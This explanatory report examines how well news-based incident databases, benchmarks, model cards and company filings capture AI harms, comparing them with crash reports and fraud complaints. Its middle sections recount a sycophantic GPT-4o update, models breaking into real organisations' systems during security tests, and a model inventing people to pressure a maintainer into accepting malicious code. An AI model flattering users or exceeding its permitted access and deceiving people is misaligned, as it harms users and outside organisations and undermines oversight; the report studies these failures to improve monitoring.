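One reason is that the labels are uncertain. The two researchers' chance-corrected agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes. By convention, firm conclusions need at least 0.80, and 0.67 is about the lowest score that supports even tentative ones. The researchers therefore treat their results on failure modes as provisional. They had particular trouble distinguishing violations of a setting's norms from violations of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the numbers for particular types.

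A bigger problem is that a benchmark could have caught some of the failures outside the "model" row. In 2023, the social media company Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its app, which has many young users. The chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues class this as a violation of norms rather than a defect in the model, but a tester could have told the chatbot it was talking to a 13-year-old and asked about the same topics. The share of incidents that a good test could have caught may therefore be well above 15%.

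The study's title also overstates its findings. The researchers ran no benchmarks and didn't check whether the systems had passed any. Their data show only where people reported harm and how the researchers classified it, so they don't establish the researchers' claim that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. The individual cases are more useful than the totals because they show how a test could miss a harm.

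### How can a test of single answers miss harm?

Safety tests often score a model one answer at a time. Jiao and colleagues describe three incidents in detail, and in each, such a score would have left out something important.

In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then spread through group chats. The girls had never used the app, so a test of whether it treated its own users safely would have missed the harm to them. A test of whether the app refused to make such images would have caught the problem immediately, but the app was designed to make them. News reports were useful here because they showed that schoolchildren had the app and were using it on one another.

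A 14-year-old developed a relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI and died by suicide. The harm built up over months. Jiao and colleagues argue that in a case like this no single message has to break a safety rule, so a test that scores each message separately can miss the danger. They didn't score the messages in this conversation, so we can't tell whether such a test would have missed it. Testers can simulate long conversations, but a simulated user doesn't become attached to a chatbot the way a lonely teenager might.

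**A school's response turned an ordinary AI error into a serious one.** In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police responded without anyone having to confirm the alert, and they handcuffed the student. A benchmark would have counted this as one false alarm. Suppose such a system examines 1,000 images a day and wrongly flags a weapon in 1 in 10,000. That error rate would look excellent, but the school would get a false alarm about every ten days. The harm from each one depends on what the school does next, which isn't a property of the model.

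Other incidents involve one dangerous answer to a single request, which benchmarks are designed to catch. For example, Jiao and colleagues mention that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a live plug with a penny.

### What do developers warn about?

Besides running benchmarks, many developers publish a *model card*, which describes a model, its intended uses and its known risks. The card might include a risk that no benchmark measures.

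*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in July 2024. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the website's blank template. Just 9,668 cards, about 2%, had real content on risks, and much of that was copied from other cards.

The researchers compared the risks in these cards with a list of 967 risks drawn from academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. They sorted all three into the same seven categories. In five of them, developers named the risk less often than it appeared among incidents:

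| Kind of risk | Model cards | Researchers' list | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories were technical failures and discriminatory or toxic output. They made up 81% of the risks in model cards and 51% of the incidents, so developers were right to worry about them. But developers wrote little about what other people might do with their models. One card for a video-generating model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which describes a capability but doesn't mention that people could use it for fraud. The incident database includes a case in which scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

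The gap between 4% and 22% for malicious use is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The percentages are shares of a total, so when a developer copies a long paragraph about bias into a model card, the share of every other risk falls. The model cards and incidents also cover different systems. The cards describe models on Hugging Face that anyone can download, many of which few people use, while the incidents include a warehouse robot and Google's image search.

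The smaller gap between researchers and incidents, 17% against 22%, is much less certain because GPT-4o sorted the incidents into categories, while people sorted the researchers' list. When Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the researchers' list too, it put 32 risks under malicious use that people had put elsewhere. Those risks are about 3% of the list, enough to account for much of the five-point gap.

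Social, economic and environmental harms made up a much larger share of the researchers' list than of the incidents. This could mean that researchers worry about things that haven't happened, or that such harms are too slow and diffuse for journalists to report. The comparison can't show which explanation is right. It does show that the news covers a different mix of harms from the experts' list, rather than simply a more complete version of it.

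### What do companies tell investors?

Companies have a stronger reason to be careful in documents with legal force. A company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and it can be liable for misleading statements.

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the kinds of AI harm that later occurred. They labelled each incident with one of 24 types of risk, then searched the company's filings for passages that mentioned the same type. They looked at the filings in force when the incident began and at the next filing. They could do this for 1,901 of their 9,001 incidents, because most of the others involved no company registered with the SEC.

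In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. In another 44.5%, the company had already disclosed it and continued to do so. The company first disclosed it after the incident in only 5.2% of cases, so companies rarely seem to have added a type of risk in response to a particular event.

News reports can reveal types of risk that company filings don't cover. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. No Alphabet filing covered that type of risk before or after.

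Across the sample, companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of *system failures*, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. The figure was only 2% for what the researchers call *social system harms*, which include disinformation, damage to the information people rely on, and concentration of power. The researchers suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it, for example through a lawsuit, and that harms spread across society rarely give any one person a claim.

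Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because large companies disclose more types of risk and also have more system failures. They randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. If chance explained the pattern, companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance, but they disclosed 1%.

Disclosure has improved overall. The share of all incidents whose risk type never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

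Even the disclosed half is a generous estimate, because a general sentence about AI making mistakes can count as a match. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. An investor who read every filing would learn that chatbots can produce harmful text, but would almost never learn what a chatbot had said to whom, which news reports cover far better.

This doesn't show that companies broke the law, because a harm can be serious for its victims but too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

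More importantly, the study can't show what the news misses. Allmendinger and colleagues started with incidents from databases that rely on the media and checked which ones were missing from company documents. If a company knew of a harm that no journalist had covered, it couldn't appear in their sample.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that many people were then using in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

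Before launching the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed datasets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had chatted with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the positive results and launched the update.

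None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test mainly measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with, so even a larger one would not have filled this gap.

OpenAI had also started using a similar signal in a kind of training where a model learns to produce answers that score highly on a set of *reward signals*. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings therefore helped cause the problem and were also among the measurements that made the update look successful.

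The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Over the next two days, OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers.

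The OpenAI update is a clear example of harmful behaviour that passed a company's tests, but a weaker example of news revealing it. OpenAI credits user feedback and its own monitoring with revealing the behaviour, and both work faster than a newspaper. The company didn't say how many people, if any, the update had harmed. Reporters may be more useful for finding such harm, because a thumbs-down doesn't show what someone did after closing the app.

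OpenAI also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The tests had stayed much the same despite this change in what heat researchers would call exposure.

### Break-ins that companies and testers found first

News outlets report some failures only after a company or tester has found and disclosed them. In 2026, several organisations discovered that AI models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. These break-ins weren't strictly deployment harms, because the models were being tested rather than used by customers, but they did affect real systems.

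In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access got into the systems of Hugging Face, the website that hosts the model cards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software flagged the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible.

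OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff investigated the alert, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this the next day. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant the models' behaviour was. OpenAI had early evidence that no journalist could have had, but took almost two months to understand it.

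OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three cases in which Anthropic's model Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

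Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-in. Reporters usually learn about harm from someone who has suffered or witnessed it, so they had little chance of finding these cases on their own. Heat deaths at home present a similar problem, except that in these cases a company had a detailed record of what happened.

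Even with that record, Anthropic did not find every case at first. In August, while collecting material for an independent review, it found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of records that its first search had missed. That search had found three of the four cases now known, a recall of 75%. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

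The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a different set of cases through its own security monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July the monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them, the first on 25 July. In the most serious case, a model invented people to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

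An outsider had therefore seen part of this attack before AISI disclosed it. But suspicious code from an unknown account doesn't show that an AI model wrote it, let alone that the model was taking a government test.

The press reported a security lapse involving Google's models before the company confirmed it. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini models got into three companies' servers in May, during a test by the security firm Irregular. Google confirmed this in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, points out that Google was by then one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. The newspaper wasn't necessarily the first to discover the break-ins, since people at Google or Irregular may already have known.

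These cases suggest that news reports are poor at finding hidden failures, but publicity still helped. Anthropic had records of its break-ins for months but searched them only after OpenAI's announcement showed what to look for.

Anthropic's benchmarks had also missed the problem, and the company acknowledged that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe. As with sycophancy, developers could measure the failure once they knew about it. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a kind of security exercise it had never run before, which mixed signs of a real system with signs of a simulated one and had no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

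Journalists who depend on a company's disclosure also depend on its explanation. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the model's values, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September after a closer investigation, and now thinks Claude dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real and recklessly pursued its task. An incident monitor that wrote its entry in July and never updated it would still blame the configuration mistake.

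## Which AI harms does the news miss or exaggerate?

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm has to pass before it appears in an AI incident database, and it can drop out at any of them. The table lists the stages and compares two invented cases, a robotaxi that injures a pedestrian and a bank's software that gives someone an unfair credit score. Each percentage is a made-up chance of passing that stage after passing the earlier ones.

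| Stage | What has to happen | Robotaxi injury | Unfair credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 95% | 60% |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 95% | 50% |
| Recording | A record of it exists and survives | 95% | 70% |
| Reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | 90% | 50% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 90% | 60% |
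| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 95% | 80% |
| **All six** | | **66%** | **5%** |

If robotaxi injuries and unfair scores each happened 1,000 times, the database would contain about 660 of the injuries and 50 of the unfair scores. The injuries would look 13 times as common, even though no single stage removes more than half of the unfair scores. Fixing one stage wouldn't help much. If the database picked up every published report, the chance that it included a given unfair score would rise only from 5% to 8.4%.

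Mengesha and colleagues list the biases that affect these chances. They include how visible the harm is, whether anyone has a reason to disclose it, how interesting journalists find it, where it happens and in what language, and whether the victims can make themselves heard. The researchers then give examples with high, moderate and low chances of inclusion:

- **High:** An American chatbot produces something shocking, the exchange goes viral and the company issues a statement. Another example is a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates.
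- **Moderate:** Someone sues over a biased algorithm, or an academic survey uncovers a harm that journalists hadn't covered. Terrorism cases also belong here, because governments may keep them quiet.
- **Low:** A credit-scoring model in a country where people don't speak English penalises certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

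These levels are the researchers' judgements rather than measured rates, but there is some evidence for each kind of gap.

### What local newspapers in Kosovo had already covered

The AI Incident Database depends on what its contributors read. When Mengesha and colleagues studied the database, 123 named people had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions (84%). Most contributors submit articles they come across, although some set up keyword alerts or translate foreign news.

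Atherton's search of Kosovo's press gives an idea of what this leaves out. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, but it accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political manipulation that the database added between May and July 2026. One set of apparently AI-generated videos showed voters from abroad arriving at the airport to support the politician Albin Kurti, and another set, dated 11 days later, showed them opposing him. A TikTok account also posted AI-generated videos that looked like election news. The one Kosovo entry outside politics describes a scam that impersonated the public broadcaster and a journalist to promote a fake cure for joint pain.

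Earlier in 2026, Atherton had found similar scams in Albania, Croatia and Bulgaria. Some were already old, including one from 2023 that used the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. Scammers use much the same template in every country, but they need a doctor or celebrity whom local people trust. A London newspaper is therefore unlikely to cover a fake advertisement that uses a Bulgarian doctor.

Local journalists or fact-checkers had already covered these cases, but the databases hadn't captured the coverage. Searching the local press can't reveal harms that local journalists also missed. It also tends to find more of the kinds of harm already common in the databases, such as fake videos, because these are public and fairly easy to recognise. It would probably still miss an unfair credit score in Kosovo.

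### Which workers get into the news?

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examines how well two databases cover harm to workers. The OECD's monitor had 600 US entries from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers among those affected. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", read the matches, and classified 57 as harming workers or putting them at risk.

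The OECD's larger number doesn't mean it found ten times as much harm. It labelled 35% of its worker entries, and 25% of all its entries, as future threats, whereas Ledford left speculative harms out of the other set. The OECD has since changed its method.

More importantly, the OECD's entries covered industries unevenly. Entries about workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where 70% of the future threats listed workers among those affected. Hollywood's strikes, which were partly about AI, had received heavy coverage. Construction, food and hospitality had few or no entries about workers, but this doesn't show that AI rarely harms builders or waiters. A waiter whose hours depend on scheduling software probably can't get a journalist's attention as easily as a famous actor who fears losing work to AI.

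Harms recorded in a database can still be hard to find. In the AI Incident Database, a search for "scheduling" matched six incidents, all about labour, but missed 51 of the 57 labour incidents. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, only 11 of them about labour, partly because the word also appears in stories about settlements with consumers.

Ledford concluded that the two databases aren't detailed or reliable enough to support policies for protecting workers. They do seem inadequate for deciding which jobs are most at risk, but a safety inspector could still learn from a single well-documented case what to look for in other workplaces.

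### Harms without a date or a known cause

Some harms develop too gradually to produce a specific event for journalists to report. Atherton describes one exception, a ChatGPT user who had customised the chatbot as a boyfriend, spent more than 20 hours a week talking to it, and felt intense grief when it lost track of their earlier conversations. This case is public because someone was willing to describe it under a pseudonym. When a person slowly stops seeing friends, there is no police report, and the person may not think of it as harm.

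Victims of unfair automated decisions may not know that software was involved. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. That harm was easy to detect because people notice when they can't log in. Eightfold AI allegedly scored job applicants in secret for employers. A rejected applicant can't tell whether a low score was the reason, so most harms of this kind would drop out at the attribution stage.

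Other harms are spread across so many people that no victim has much reason to investigate. In one entry, a pricing tool allegedly helped California petrol stations coordinate higher prices. Each driver would have paid only a little extra, and nothing at the pump would have shown why.

Of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, five were about prices, rents, hiring or layoffs, while 27 were about scams and impersonation. The difference partly reflects what the editors were researching. But all five titles include the word "allegedly", which suggests that these harms mostly become visible once someone makes an accusation. If nobody has the money or information to accuse anyone, the harm is unlikely to appear in a database.

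### How the news can exaggerate

**Several entries can describe the same case.** Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like an enormous increase. Many of the entries repeated a case or described a general problem rather than a particular person. Without those, there was one case in 2024 and three in 2025, which is too few to show a trend. (It's also far too few to be a count of such conversations, since most of them stay private.)

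Counting articles would exaggerate even more. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 565 reports on 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, an average of 7.5 each.

**Databases include harms that nobody has proved.** The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event", so an accusation is enough. For example, it includes a claim that an AI-enabled navigation system contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery in 2023. A court might find that the surgeon was at fault or that the stroke had another cause. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases, they also counted harms alleged in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation.

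It seems better for an incident database to include allegations, label them clearly and update them after a ruling than to wait for a verdict. Waiting would make the data more accurate, but lawsuits can take years, so the entries would come too late for early warning. The AI Incident Database labels allegations and revises some titles when editors review old entries.

**Some "AI" harms involve fairly ordinary software.** In January 2026, a navigation system in Washington state reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge, injuring seven people. A month later, an Amazon van got stuck on tidal mudflats in England after following GPS directions. The database includes both, but drivers were following bad satnav directions long before the current interest in AI. Either every route planner counts as AI and the database is missing many years of accidents, or these two entries exaggerate the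 harm from AI.

**Reported incidents can surge after a famous case.** Abraham and colleagues classified each month by the number of incidents and its recent trend. After fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, their method showed "rapid expansion" in self-driving incidents, which ended within 6 to 12 months. Journalists may have been paying more attention. But Uber suspended its self-driving operations after the 2018 crash, so part of the later fall in incidents could be real. The official crash reports that the researchers used for comparison start in 2019, too late to show which explanation is right.

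**Headlines can make weak evidence sound stronger.** In early 2026, the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, *The Guardian* ran a story on the subject with "study finds" in its headline. The blog post was an informal summary of database entries, which can't show how common the fraud is, but a reader who saw only the headline would have thought someone had measured it.

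### Can two incomplete lists show how much is missing?

Researchers in other fields use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate how many cases are missing from their records. It was developed for counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, catch a second group and see how many already have marks. With databases, the two catches are two lists of incidents. If the lists contain *a* and *b* incidents and share *m* of them, the estimated total is:

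total = a × b / m

Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 are on both. The first list then contains 40% of the second list's incidents. If the second list is a fair sample of everything that happened, the first contains about 40% of all incidents, so the estimated total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. Together the lists contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 are on neither.

The correction can change a comparison between groups as well as the total. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applies the method to overlapping lists of US military personnel with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Before correction, the annual rate was 0.57 per 100,000 among those deployed in the 1991 Gulf War and 0.38 among the rest, a ratio of 1.5. After correction, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of about 1.7, because the lists had missed a larger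 share of the deployed cases. The estimates depend on the statistical model, though, with totals for the deployed group ranging from 40 to 53 cases across six models.

*Capture-recapture gives too low an estimate if the harms that are easy to find for one database are also easy to find for the other, because the lists then overlap too much.* Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms, of which newspapers cover 200. Two databases each independently find half of the 200, so each has 100 incidents and they share 50. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 50 = 200, which is the correct number of harms in the news but misses the 800 that no newspaper covered.

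AI incident databases have this problem because they rely on much the same news. The estimate would also depend on matching entries correctly between databases, since a missed match makes *m* too small and the estimated total too high.

The estimated total number of incidents depends heavily on how much the databases overlap. Allmendinger and colleagues' merged list contains 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, plus 6,129 found only in the OECD's monitor. If the OECD's monitor also had 80% of the 2,872, the estimated total would be about 10,500. If it had half, the total would be about 15,100. Both percentages are invented, and either total would mainly estimate how many harms had reached the news.

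A more useful estimate would need lists from different kinds of sources, such as hospital records, insurance claims, complaints to regulators and companies' own logs. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems in this way to estimate how many deadly incidents at sea they all missed. Even so, every system may miss some incidents, such as a boat sinking with no survivors or witnesses.

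### What crash reports show

Self-driving cars are one of the few kinds of AI for which there is a list of collisions that doesn't depend on news coverage. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report any collision within ten days.

Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which wasn't statistically significant.

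The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as rare or rapidly expanding, using each source separately. The two sources agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. In more than half the months, the database had no incidents. So the database was almost useless for telling which months had more crashes.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to the database, because the two sources cover somewhat different events. The database's incidents include Teslas with a human driver supervising and some crashes outside California. The paper also describes the comparison as covering 85 months, but its dates span only 74. Still, these problems probably don't explain most of such a large difference.

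National figures suggest a similar gap. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required reports of certain self-driving crashes since 2021. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The AI Incident Database doesn't seem to have a published count for the same years, but Abraham and colleagues found no more than four incidents in any month up to February 2025. The database could therefore have had at most 48 for 2024, about 9% of the federal number.

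The federal number isn't an exact count of crashes either. NHTSA warns that more than one company may report the same crash, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that early reports may be incomplete or unverified. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes in which automated driving was on during the 30 seconds beforehand. These happened in less than five years, while the AI Incident Database had only 75 self-driving incidents in more than ten years.

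Most of the federal reports are about property damage, and a newspaper has little reason to cover a dented bumper, so the news doesn't necessarily miss over 90% of serious crashes. Flood records extracted from the news had high recall for severe floods, and the same may be true of fatal robotaxi crashes. Comparing only crashes with injuries or deaths would be a better test.

The comparison is rougher for scams. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database about Americans who lost money in 2025 to investment scams that used deepfakes. In the same year, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. One entry can cover many victims, so the ratio of 4,400 to 21 doesn't measure recall. Using a language model, the researchers estimated that the 21 entries represented between 23 and 970,166 people, a range too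 wide to be useful.

The FBI's number is probably far too low as well. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. At that rate, 4,400 complaints would imply about 92,000 victims. That estimate may be too high, because the average loss in these complaints was about $144,000, and people who lose that much are more likely to complain than people who lose $50. On the other hand, some victims may never realise that the video they trusted was fake.

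### Which gaps are peculiar to AI?

Many of these gaps also exist for heat. African heatwaves are missing from disaster databases, much as Kosovo's deepfakes were missing from the AI Incident Database. Journalists covering AI or disasters prefer sudden events, so they are more likely to report a robotaxi crash than a biased credit score, and a volcanic eruption than a drought. Heat and AI also harm many people in private, in overheated flats or in long conversations with chatbots.

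Attribution is also a problem in both fields, but it's easier to solve for heat. Even if death certificates don't mention heat, researchers can look up the temperature later and estimate excess deaths. For most AI harms, only the company or the user has a record of what the system did. Researchers can therefore calculate a reporting ratio for heatwaves all over the world, but they can make similar comparisons for AI mostly in cases like California's self-driving cars.

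People also have more reasons to hide AI harms than heat harms. A company may want to protect its reputation, and a scammer wants victims to believe a fake video is real. Governments can play down heat deaths, but they can't hide the heat, because weather satellites measure it.

Exaggeration is also more of a problem in news about AI than in news about heat. Heat deaths are usually undercounted, and few journalists would blame heat for a death just to make the story more interesting. But "AI" in a headline can attract readers even when the software is an ordinary route planner.

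That attraction may fade as a harm becomes familiar. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty among the things that make an incident more likely to enter a database. A country's first deepfake scam may make the front page, but the thousandth may go unreported. A fall in reported scams could therefore mean that there are fewer victims or that journalists have lost interest.

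## Can AI harms be measured against how much the systems are used?

Heat researchers can check the news against reanalysis, but AI has no equivalent. As explained earlier, a rise in reports of AI harm can reflect more use (exposure), more harm per use (the harm rate) or a greater chance that each harm gets reported:

reported harms = exposure × harm rate × chance of being reported

Suppose reports of some harm rise 3.5-fold while use rises fivefold. If the chance that a harm is reported stays the same, harm per use changes by a factor of 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, a fall of 30%. If that chance halves, perhaps because journalists have lost interest, harm per use changes by a factor of 3.5 / (5 × 0.5) = 1.4, a rise of 40%. The same figures for reports and use could therefore mean that each use of AI is getting safer or more dangerous. Total harm rises either way, by 3.5-fold if the chance of reporting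 stays the same and sevenfold if it halves.

Companies' servers keep records of use, but the chance that a harm gets reported is much harder to estimate, because that requires knowing about harms nobody reported.

### A method for comparing two years

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to make such comparisons with public data. An analyst starts with a precise *monitoring question*, which has four parts:

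- the subject, meaning who or what is at risk
- the opportunity, meaning what exposes them to the harm
- the risk event, meaning the harm to count
- the timeframe

A precise question about self-driving cars is how many crashes with injury or property damage they have per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. "Chatbot harm" needs a similarly precise definition because it could mean a death, a bad conversation or a badly designed product, and the three may grow at different rates.

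The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash reports to a regulator |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and user numbers |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains |

Analysts should abstain from giving an estimate if the experts can't agree or if their estimates span more than a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues abstained when they tried to measure data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. In the industry data they used, confirmed breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. The size of the firm was unknown in roughly 70% of the sector's breaches, and nobody knew how many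 attacks had failed, so they had no usable figure for exposure.

If the evidence is good enough, the two trends put the harm in one of four categories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

"Mitigating" sounds reassuring, but total harm can still grow if use rises faster than the harm rate falls.

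The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor so that the result reflects their uncertainty. A factor of 2 around an estimate of 4 million means a 95% range from 2 million to 8 million. A program then draws random values for all four estimates many times and counts how often each category comes up. It treats changes of less than about 5% as flat. If the direction of a trend differs between draws, the program moves some of the weight to a fifth category, "unclassifiable".

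This is better than a single verdict that a small error could reverse. But the analyst chooses the uncertainty factors by judgement, so the final percentages look more exact than they are.

### Are chatbots getting safer for people with suicidal thoughts?

The main case study compares the number of conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which a US user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

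The AI Incident Database was little help in counting them. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 produced the earlier estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Six entries were about individual people and three about safety tests in which researchers had provoked bad answers, but nearly all of the estimate came from two general stories. One reviewed chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The other reported an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That number measures exposure, since a person can show such signs and still get a good answer.

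Mengesha and colleagues therefore built a separate estimate from usage figures:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from about 75% to 60%. Scaling up to include the other platforms gives 34 million weekly US users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
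3. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, which is the exposure.
4. The researchers assumed that chatbots answered badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

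Exposure tripled while harm rose about 1.7 times, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. The verdict was "mitigating", with medium confidence.

With the researchers' uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The program uses the difference, about 69%, as the total weight for the four categories and leaves the rest unclassifiable. The published result was 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

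The direction is plausible, but the estimate of millions of harmful conversations is probably far too high. The percentages in step 4 come from OpenAI's tests on conversations it chose because they were likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average use, but the case study applies them to every conversation about suicide.

If the true rates were a tenth as high throughout, there would be 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the trend would be the same. So the verdict could still hold despite this mistake if the models improved about as much in ordinary conversations as in difficult ones. There is some evidence that they did, since OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its standards became 65% less common in real use after its autumn 2025 update. That is close to the assumed fall from 20% to 8%, a 60% reduction.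 There is no similar check on the larger assumed fall, from 60% to 20% in August.

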